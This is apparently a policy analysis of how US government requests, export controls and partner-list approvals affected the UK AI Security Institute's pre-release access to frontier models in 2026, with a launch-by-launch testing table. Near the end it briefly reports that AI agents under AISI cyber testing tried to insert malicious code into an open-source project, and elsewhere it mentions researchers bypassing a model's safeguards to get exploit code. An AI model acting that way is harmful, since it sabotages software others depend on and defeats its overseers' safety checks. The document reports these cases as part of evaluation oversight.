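There is little evidence about what has happened since. As of 13 October, AISI had "once again" received access to major US models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Ten days later, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. The most recent official statement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, dates from the turn of December. It reported that Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had asked AI companies to be transparent, and was offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation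 of their models. A government might make that offer whether AISI was receiving every important model or only some of them. The government also doesn't routinely say which models AISI is testing, so AISI could miss another one without the public hearing about it, and it is unknown whether access has held since October.

### From "asked" to "ban"

News outlets used increasingly strong words for the American action over three weeks. Politico wrote that the White House had "asked". Bloomberg's headline in September said Trump had told the companies to withhold their models, while the story beneath it said his administration had "requested" this. By 12 October, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit said the administration had told the companies to withhold models until US authorities "deemed them secure", under a policy that "required White House approval". LBC called it a "ban" that same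 week, as did a Press Association story that LBC published as *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. None of these later stories offers new evidence for the stronger words.

Politico traced the request to ONCD, the office that Sean Cairncross runs. None of the accounts describes Trump making the request, approving it or discussing it with Burnham when they met. He may have known about it, and he is responsible for what his staff do, but the stronger wording, "Trump tells", implies a personal decision that nobody has reported.

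"Request" is an accurate word for the action, because the reports do not mention a statute, a licence or a penalty that would have given it legal force. In August, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*, a White House official had said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". If so, both companies were free to refuse ONCD, but they may not have been able to do so without consequences. According to enikos.gr's Greek rendering of Politico's story, they had to choose between withholding models from AISI and risking the displeasure of the Trump White House. Reuters' phrase about "running afoul" of the administration suggests the same kind of pressure.

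Finally, the words "ban" and "approval" imply that AISI might never receive a model, while Politico's report describes a delay. If AISI only has to wait for American tests, it can receive the model when they end, whatever the results. However, the senior official also wanted US systems to be secure before partners received a model, which could take much longer than testing it. A model may reveal thousands of software flaws, and nobody can say in advance when the last important one will be fixed, so a delay on those terms would have no clear end date.

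The difference is especially important for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic never put on general sale. When a model is on general sale, AISI can at least buy access on launch day and test the version that customers get, but it had no such fallback for Mythos 5.1. In his speech six weeks after the launch, Narayan did not say that AISI had the model.

### GPT-6 Astra and the policy for "every new frontier model"

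AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with the senior official's description of the policy. AISI was able to test Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched two days earlier. Astra was OpenAI's most powerful model, and Jones notes that the company rated its cyber capabilities as "critical", so any sensible definition of "frontier model" would include it. Bloomberg called the request a "change of US policy", whereas the official presented it as established practice.

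The simplest reconciliation is that American testers had already examined Astra. The policy, as the official described it, concerns who tests a model first, so it would not stop AISI from testing it second. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that in late June OpenAI's executives complained that the voluntary 30-day review in Trump's executive order did not exist yet. But by 4 August officials were meeting technology leaders to finalise a review process for "closed" models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). US testers could have had Astra for most of August and finished before AISI began. On this account, the official told the truth, and AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 because the American review of that model was still under way.

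Alternatively, ONCD may have made its request after AISI had tested Astra. None of the reports dates the request. If it came in mid-September, Bloomberg was right to call it a change, and the official was stretching the word "policy" to cover a looser habit of American control over new models. The official had some basis for this, since in June ONCD and another White House office had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But a mid-September request cannot explain why AISI did not receive a model on 1 September. For that, ONCD must have approached Anthropic before OpenAI, which is possible, given that Anthropic's models had caused the most trouble in Washington over the summer.

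The two models also reached users in different ways, which may have affected how the White House treated them. OpenAI was about to release Astra to the public, so keeping it from AISI would have gained the US a few days at most. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations. An official worried about foreign access would have had much more reason to object to sharing Mythos 5.1.

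OpenAI may also have received the request before Astra's launch and shared the model with AISI anyway, though no source has suggested this. A company can disregard an informal request, and one that did would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Or the official may have overstated the case. People who defend a controversial decision often present it as routine. "Every new frontier model" sounds too broad if it includes models from April, when AISI had the original Mythos early enough to release findings within a week of the announcement. The statement could still be true of April if American testers also went first then, but the official did not claim that.

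An earlier American test of Astra seems slightly more likely than the other explanations, since it is consistent with both the official's and the Cabinet Office's accounts and doesn't require separate approaches to the two companies. The dates when ONCD made its request and when US testers finished with Astra would settle most of the question, but neither is public.

### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

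Of the four possible explanations for a model not being shared, a formal order is the least likely here. The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models on 12 June and lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Nobody has reported a second order in September. The June order had obvious effects, shutting out foreign staff at American AI companies and leading Anthropic to take its most advanced models off the world market for some weeks. Nothing similar accompanied Mythos 5.1, and no outlet has reported Anthropic citing a legal prohibition.

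An informal request fits much better. Officials in Whitehall suspected one about two weeks before Politico reported it, so their suspicion did not come from that story. ONCD did make such a request at some point, and Anthropic's announcement shows that it was discussing access to the model with the US government. LBC says the request "led Anthropic to stop UK officials from reviewing" Mythos 5.1. That is probably too confident, because it assumes that the request came before the launch, and because Politico, which had spoken to an American official, wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed.

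The government may also have influenced the outcome without anyone mentioning AISI. In August CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that receive their most sensitive models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeats the report and includes the White House's reply that participation was "voluntary". If officials had approved only American partners for Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, Anthropic would have launched it only in the United States, and AISI would have been excluded because it was foreign. This would be consistent with de Zoete's statement that no organisation outside the US had the model. The distinction matters for accountability. If ONCD asked Anthropic to keep the model from AISI, somebody in the White House made a decision about a British public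 body and can be asked to justify it, whereas officials working through a list of partners may not have considered AISI.

Anticipatory compliance is also plausible, because Anthropic had a lot to lose. Minval reports that the US government had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over a defence contract, that relations had recently improved, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks. A company in that position might hold back a model from a foreign government without being asked. But Anthropic was already talking to officials about who should have Mythos 5.1, so it had less need to guess what they wanted. Anticipation may have made it quicker to agree, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

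The case for purely commercial or practical reasons is weaker. Anthropic's life-sciences verification scheme had only just enrolled its first participants, according to Jones, and a company may reasonably start a new scheme in its home country. But AISI had tested the previous versions, so it was not a new customer in need of vetting. A general wish for secrecy doesn't explain much either, since ITPro reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to similar organisations in the US. Anthropic could have lacked the staff to support a second government tester, though it has not said so.

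The most likely explanation is that the US government influenced the decision, either through a specific request about AISI or through its control over the list of partners. Anthropic gave AISI the original Mythos in April and gave it Mythos and Fable again before their June release, so it would probably have done the same in September without some pressure from Washington.

### The models of 22 September

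Nobody has established that AISI was not given Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The link between these models and the White House request comes from ITPro, which reported that AISI would not get access to the new models and that the White House had asked both companies not to share "these" until US authorities had tested them. ITPro attributed this to Politico, but other outlets describe Politico's story as being about new models in general, with Mythos 5.1 as its only example. ITPro asked both companies for confirmation and had received no answer when it published. Accounts of De Zoete's letter mention only Mythos 5.1 and Astra.

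ITPro's reading also fits poorly with the dates. The models were already out when Politico published on 24 September. If ONCD made its request after the launch, it was too late to affect testing before release. If it made the request earlier, the time for AISI to test these models had already passed, and asking the companies to wait would only have mattered for special versions, such as ones with the safeguards removed.

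If AISI did not receive these models, a formal order is again an unlikely explanation. An export restriction would also have kept them from foreign customers, and nobody has reported one. A request from ONCD would be the natural explanation, because two competitors would have stopped sharing at the same time, and ONCD reportedly approached both. In this respect, the case for a request would be stronger than for Mythos 5.1, where only one company held back.

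Anticipatory compliance would be a less plausible explanation for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI had let AISI test Astra less than three weeks earlier, apparently without fear of the consequences, so something would have had to change its mind. It might have noticed that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States and guessed that the government would want OpenAI to do the same. But if ONCD had asked OpenAI to wait, that would explain the change without any guessing by the company.

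Practical reasons are more plausible here than for Mythos 5.1, and they may have been AISI's as much as the companies'. De Zoete wrote that the models AISI tests "represent industry-wide capability jumps", so a smaller release might not qualify. The Cabinet Office had described Astra as OpenAI's most powerful model, so Sol and Luna were presumably less capable members of the same family. With limited staff, and having just finished testing Astra, AISI might reasonably have decided not to ask for them.

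## Orders, requests and other means of government influence

The officials who asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make AISI wait are not reported to have cited any law, yet Anthropic appears to have agreed. Three months earlier, a legally binding order had led the company to take its two newest models offline for more than two weeks. In July the official who runs American export controls told Congress that developers now knew his agency could limit a model's distribution if they didn't cooperate voluntarily. These events give a developer good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion, although there is no public evidence of a threat over AISI itself.

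### The June 2026 export restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

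At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the US. This definition clearly includes a British government institute.

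Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the bypass was too narrow to justify recalling a product. The company, which was not a neutral tester, later reported that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). The government does not appear to have published that evaluation.

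Lutnick lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

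The European Commission responded within two days, accepting that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but saying that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said more bluntly that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk," according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the Commission then discussed access with the White House. The article is inconsistent about what the EU had lost, because it lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that the order cut off but also reports that ENISA had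 still been negotiating for access a few days earlier.

Foreign testers almost certainly lost access as well. Anthropic's announcement contained no exception for evaluators, and Chatham House notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from partner countries. But Anthropic says AISI helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so its pre-release work was already done. The order could therefore interrupt only AISI's post-release work on the models, which British officials do not seem to have described. If Lutnick had sent the same letter two weeks earlier, AISI would have had to stop testing before the launch.

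### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which allows BIS to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and one in the Export Administration Regulations that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of these grounds against every foreign person as unprecedented. The order was also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos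 5*.

Using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release. In three earlier opinions, still on its website, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that BIS doesn't already have it.

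Commerce could reply that access gives away more than it seems to, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of using this technique, called distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this argument is unlikely to succeed. The regulations already exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

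The government's power to block a safety institute's testing may depend on how the institute tests. If AISI's staff send questions to a model that stays on Anthropic's computers, the government's power to stop them is doubtful. If Anthropic gave AISI the weights, that would probably count as releasing technology in the legal sense, and an order against it would be much easier to defend.

None of this helped Anthropic much in June. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but both models had already been offline for eleven days. A developer that is fairly confident of winning such a case could still prefer not to provoke the letter.

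### Why a developer might agree to a request

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licensing. Critics said the export controls amounted to licensing anyway, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

At the July hearing Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary pathway in the executive order. He also said that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. BIS can therefore act quickly, and officials elsewhere in government have less opportunity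 to object.

Kessler's answer is the best documentary evidence of why a developer might comply with a request that has no legal force. As an official, he publicly told developers that declining to join a voluntary scheme could lead to legal restrictions. However, he was talking about the scheme as a whole, and the account of the hearing does not mention foreign institutes.

Kessler's warning could still cover them, depending on how developers read the scheme. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* emphasises that, under the executive order, the US government sees a qualifying model before any other "trusted partner". A developer that let AISI test a model first would arguably depart from that sequence. A cautious lawyer at either company could have had the warning in mind when ONCD asked for American testing to come first.

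If the June order followed a request that Anthropic had turned down, every later request would look much more like a final warning. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether officials had invited the company to pause or restrict the models voluntarily before issuing the directive. The Harvard essay describes the letter that delivered the order as arriving without warning. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the bypass, so they had spoken, but it is unclear when, or whether anyone had asked for a pause.

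OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is a documented case of a developer complying with an informal request. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic order, the company announced that, at the government's request, its new models would go at first only to a few "trusted partners", whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and the best path to wider availability in the following weeks. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement without naming the company, but the description matches the request to OpenAI reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI may have complied because it feared an order like Anthropic's. It was also working with officials on a process for future releases, so it had reasons to be helpful even if it did not feel threatened.

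When Anthropic got its models back, it promised Washington that it would give designated US government partners "expanded early access" to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to assign technical staff to work alongside the government's testers and to provide a "significant" amount of computing power for their research. These promises do not rule out testing by anyone else, and Anthropic presented them partly as a continuation of earlier work. Lutnick's letter of 26 June records a promise by Anthropic to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter does not define "releases". The term could include the order in which foreign bodies receive a model, but no public document says so.

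The headline of *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". If ONCD approached Anthropic in late August about Mythos 5.1, the company would have had little to lose by agreeing to a delay, while refusing would have put the truce at risk for the sake of an institute to which it had promised no models.

### Government approval of who receives a model

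The approved list that came with Lutnick's letter of 26 June gave the government a direct say in who could use Mythos 5. By 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share the model with foreigners, but it was still seeking the government's agreement on who should have it. Anthropic said that day that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval, and that it was still coordinating with the government to reach the "domestic and international partners" in Project Glasswing.

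In September, Anthropic said much the same about Mythos 5.1 in a statement that Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* translated into Russian. The September restriction therefore seems to continue the summer's practice. CNBC's August report about partner lists fits the same pattern.

Government approval of recipients is the means of influence most likely to have affected AISI's access to Mythos 5.1, because it requires neither a threat nor a separate decision about AISI. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, as would be expected if officials had so far approved only American recipients. The government's approval of Mythos 5 recipients in June is documented, and press reports say the practice continued into August, but it is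 an inference that this practice kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

A partner list drawn up for customers is poorly suited to a safety institute. A power company wants to use Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in its own systems, and officials can sensibly ask whether the company will keep the model secure. AISI wants to test what the model can do, including anything the developer and American testers may have missed. If officials treat them as the same kind of recipient, AISI has to wait with the foreign customers, even when its results would also have been useful to the US government.

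### Contracts, investigations and a share sale

The government can also put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy from it. Before the events of September, it had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over a defence contract. Such a designation can exclude a company from defence work and lead other contractors to drop its products, so the company may lose far more than the original contract. Relations improved after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump at the G7 summit in June. Trump later said he no longer regarded the company as a national security threat.

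The designation shows that the administration would act against an American developer over a disagreement, but that dispute was about a defence contract, not foreign testing. There are no reports of an official mentioning contracts when asking either company to hold back a model. A link between the requests and the threat of losing contracts is only a possibility, though executives who had been through the episode would see it without being told. Trump's change of mind after one meeting may have made them even more cautious, because it suggested that the company's standing depended heavily on his goodwill.

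An agency investigating a company can demand documents and testimony, which takes up executives' time and can reveal embarrassing material even if the company has broken no law. At the end of September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation was public within a week of Politico's story about the request, but no outlet has reported a link between them. An industry-wide inquiry is also a clumsy way to influence two companies, because it affects their competitors too. An official could still hint that cooperation on other matters would be noticed, but there is no evidence that this has happened over model sharing.

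Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gave it another reason to avoid a second export order. Minval Politika reports that the company was worth close to $1 trillion and was preparing to list within weeks when it launched Mythos 5.1. A company must tell prospective investors about serious risks to its business, and a second order would have been one of them. The order could have delayed the sale or lowered the share price. Even a one per cent fall in the valuation would be about $10 billion, a large loss to risk for a few weeks of testing by AISI.

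There is no evidence that officials promised to help with the listing or threatened to obstruct it. The listing is better evidence for anticipatory compliance, since Anthropic's executives could work out without being told how a quarrel with the White House might harm the company, but it does not establish that they did so.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

American officials may criticise a company, argue with it and ask it for favours, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits them from using threats of government action to make it suppress somebody's speech. The Supreme Court has made this distinction in a few cases, none of them about anything like an AI model.

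In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. But it thanked the distributor in advance for his cooperation, reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and passed its lists to the local police. An officer then visited to ask what he had done about the books. The distributor stopped selling them, and their publishers sued. The US Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor had been legally free to ignore the notices.

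In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA, a gun-rights group, could pursue its claim against Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator. The NRA alleged that she had met executives of the Lloyd's insurance market and offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The question was whether her conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. Judges may consider an official's words, tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

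Murthy v. Missouri, decided the same year, shows that such claims are hard to bring. Two states and five social media users sued, saying that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court rejected their request for an injunction without deciding whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. It found that the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and that the plaintiffs had not adequately connected particular removals to particular officials.

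The known facts of the ONCD request only weakly support a claim of coercion under Vullo. ONCD does not issue export licences, but that alone does not rule out coercion, because the Rhode Island commission had no power to prosecute. Kessler had spoken publicly of consequences, though he worked for a different department and was discussing a broader scheme. The wording of the request is not public. The unnamed official who defended the request gave a reason for it and did not mention a penalty. Neither company has said that it felt threatened.

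A court would also have to decide whether anyone's speech was at stake. Giving AISI access to a model lets the institute use a product, which looks more like a business transaction than publishing a book. However, in Junger v. Daley (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Legion makes a related argument in its complaint against the June order, that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. These arguments are stronger for a developer that wants to publish its model than for one that wants to show it privately to a foreign government. If the government could constitutionally order a developer not to show its model to a foreign government, a threat to issue that order would be hard to describe as censorship.

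AISI would be a poor plaintiff because the Supreme Court held in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The developer would be best placed to sue, but it would have little wish to challenge a government whose goodwill it had just shown it valued. If it also had commercial reasons for the delay, it would face a problem similar to the one in Murthy, because it would struggle to show that government pressure was the cause. No court appears to have applied these cases to the sharing of AI models.

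### Lobbying and investment from the other side

Britain also tried to influence who received these models, mostly by lobbying Washington. After the June order, the government of Sir Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, spent a weekend pressing the White House to restore British access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article says Washington told the British there was "zero chance", but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* attributes the phrase to a source familiar with the matter who spoke to the Telegraph. City AM adds that officials expected any relaxation to apply to all countries. That is roughly what happened on 1 July, when Britain regained access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else. There is no sign that its lobbying made a difference.

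Narayan's lobbying over the September request seems to have worked better than Britain's effort in June. In June the White House would have had to exempt Britain from a legally binding order that the Commerce Department had issued under national-security powers, and other allies would have wanted the same. The September request was informal, which made it much easier to drop. The White House had no letter to withdraw or legal finding to revise, and it could let AISI back in without announcing anything, but it could also make the same request again just as easily.

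Britain has some influence over the developers. It can offer them government contracts, sites for data centres and a place to hire researchers, and its agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover both joint research with AISI and wider economic cooperation. A company that hopes to expand in Britain therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with AISI. However, there is no evidence that Britain has made investment or contracts conditional on access to models, and its agreement with Google DeepMind expressly rules out using contracts this way.

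Investment can also weaken Britain's position, because a government that wants American companies to build data centres may be reluctant to complain publicly when one of them withholds a model. In September British officials played down the request while privately worrying about it. They may have done so to protect investment, but they were also negotiating with the White House, and a public row would have made the talks harder.

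Some analysts think British influence will decline whatever ministers do. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 story that any national AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so has less reason to share early access with a network of foreign institutes. The October reversal is some evidence against his view, since the administration gave way within weeks. But Britain got its access back by persuading the White House, and would have to do so again if this administration or a later one wanted American testers to go first.

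## Which models were tested before release

Between late 2024 and August 2026, AISI tested at least five major American models before release, and probably a sixth. For launches since 1 September 2026, only two cases are confirmed: AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but not Mythos 5.1. These numbers are too small to establish that pressure from Washington changed what developers shared. The launches also differ in ways that would have affected sharing even without that pressure.

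### The record, launch by launch

The best evidence of a test before release is a clear statement from the institute or the developer. AISI's list of its own work, which runs to 26 October 2026, includes two joint pre-deployment evaluations with the American institute, now CAISI, in late 2024. They covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The list also mentions a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports AISI's tests of how Astra behaves when a cybersecurity task gets difficult.

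Other sources show that AISI tested a model but not when. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI as testing leading systems "before and after deployment", so a published result may come from a model that had already been released. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's scores for GPT-5.5 but not the date AISI got the model. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a company statement, describes AISI attacking OpenAI's safeguards from May 2025, including those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some of this work probably came before GPT-5's launch that August, but it was part of a continuing programme not tied to any one launch.

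AISI probably tested Claude Opus 5 before its release, though this has to be inferred. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes AISI's judgement of the model while reviewing its system card. AISI's list has no separate post about the model, so the quotation most likely comes from the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 carries the launch date, 24 July, and describes its contents as pre-deployment evaluations, so AISI would have finished the work before launch.

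Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, and Claude Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. In September, the trade publication ITPro mistakenly wrote that AISI had access to Mythos 5 "when it first launched in April", so anyone relying on that report would count two tested models as one.

Each row of the table is one launch, so products a company launched together share a row. "Timing unclear" means the institute tested the model, but possibly only after release. "Not disclosed" means the sources for that row do not settle the question.

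| Model | Developer | Release | AISI before release? | CAISI before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Late 2024 | Yes | Yes, jointly | AISI |
| o1 | OpenAI | Late 2024 | Yes | Yes, jointly | AISI |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | 2025 | Timing unclear | Timing unclear | *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Timing unclear | Not disclosed | *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* |
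| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | Yes | Not disclosed | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026, limited partners | Yes | Not disclosed | The Star; AISI |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Spring 2026 | Timing unclear | Not disclosed | Digital Watch |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Yes | Not disclosed | Hansard |
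| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July 2026 | Probably | Not disclosed | thezvi |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 12 August 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | No for Mythos 5.1; not disclosed for Fable 5.1 | Not disclosed | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Yes | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not; unconfirmed | Not disclosed | ITPro |
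| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not; unconfirmed | Not disclosed | ITPro |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Announced 30 September 2026 | Timing unclear | Not disclosed | The Indian Express |

The table leaves out several intermediate releases, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The CAISI column is much weaker than the AISI column because most of the sources are about AISI, and CAISI has published little about American models. CAISI may have tested every model in the table.

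Little is public about the testing of some companies' models, as the rows for Meta and xAI show. AISI's list has no post about Meta's Muse models or xAI's Grok models. xAI signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026, so CAISI may well have tested Grok 4.6, which 9to5Mac reported as new that August. Axios reported the launch of Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026, but Meta was not among the five companies that had such agreements in May.

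Gemini 4 Argon is hard to classify because Google released it in stages. Google announced the model on 30 September with restricted access, according to 9to5Google, and Britain's AI minister confirmed on 12 October that AISI was evaluating it. AISI could have begun before the announcement, or received the model afterwards but before most customers did.

### Differences behind a "yes"

A "yes" can refer to different kinds of test. AISI assessed whether a snapshot of Opus 4.5 was misaligned, meaning that it might act against its users' intentions. For Fable 5, AISI helped to attack the safeguards. A developer could let AISI run one of these tests but withhold the model version needed for the other, and the entry would still be "yes".

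The depth of access also varied. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, in configurations the public never saw, along with internal security information. That is far more access than receiving a finished model two weeks before launch. The table would still show a "yes" if Anthropic had been giving AISI only the finished model by 2026.

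OpenAI reports in the Astra card that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days to test the model and could read its reasoning for only two of them. Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model, partly because the testing period was so short. OpenAI does not state in the card how long AISI's tests lasted.

AISI's access could also continue after launch. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AISI was testing Anthropic and OpenAI models in late July when some of their agents tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. AISI later identified one of the models as Mythos 5. AISI, a British government body, was therefore using a restricted Anthropic model about a month after the US lifted its export restriction and about a month before Anthropic launched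 Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement. The September exclusion looks like a change, because AISI would not have had Mythos 5 in July if US officials had been keeping every foreign organisation away from Anthropic's restricted models all summer.

The two institutes stopped publishing joint reports on unreleased American models around the end of the Biden administration, so the request of September 2026 cannot be the reason. They had agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them, and they published the two joint evaluations within a month of each other at the end of that year. The next one on AISI's list is from July 2026 and covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. The institutes may have continued to test American models together without publishing the results.

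### Late and missing tests without government pressure

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had limited early access to models in its first year, when the US government was encouraging cooperation. In May 2024 it reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before deployment, but gave only one frontier model as an example. The results it published that month were for models already public. By October it had carried out "several pre-deployment tests".

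Company reluctance may explain the slow start, since the Bletchley statement did not oblige any developer to hand over a model. AISI's small size may also explain it. The institute had only just passed 30 technical researchers in May 2024, too few to test every important model even if the companies had offered them all.

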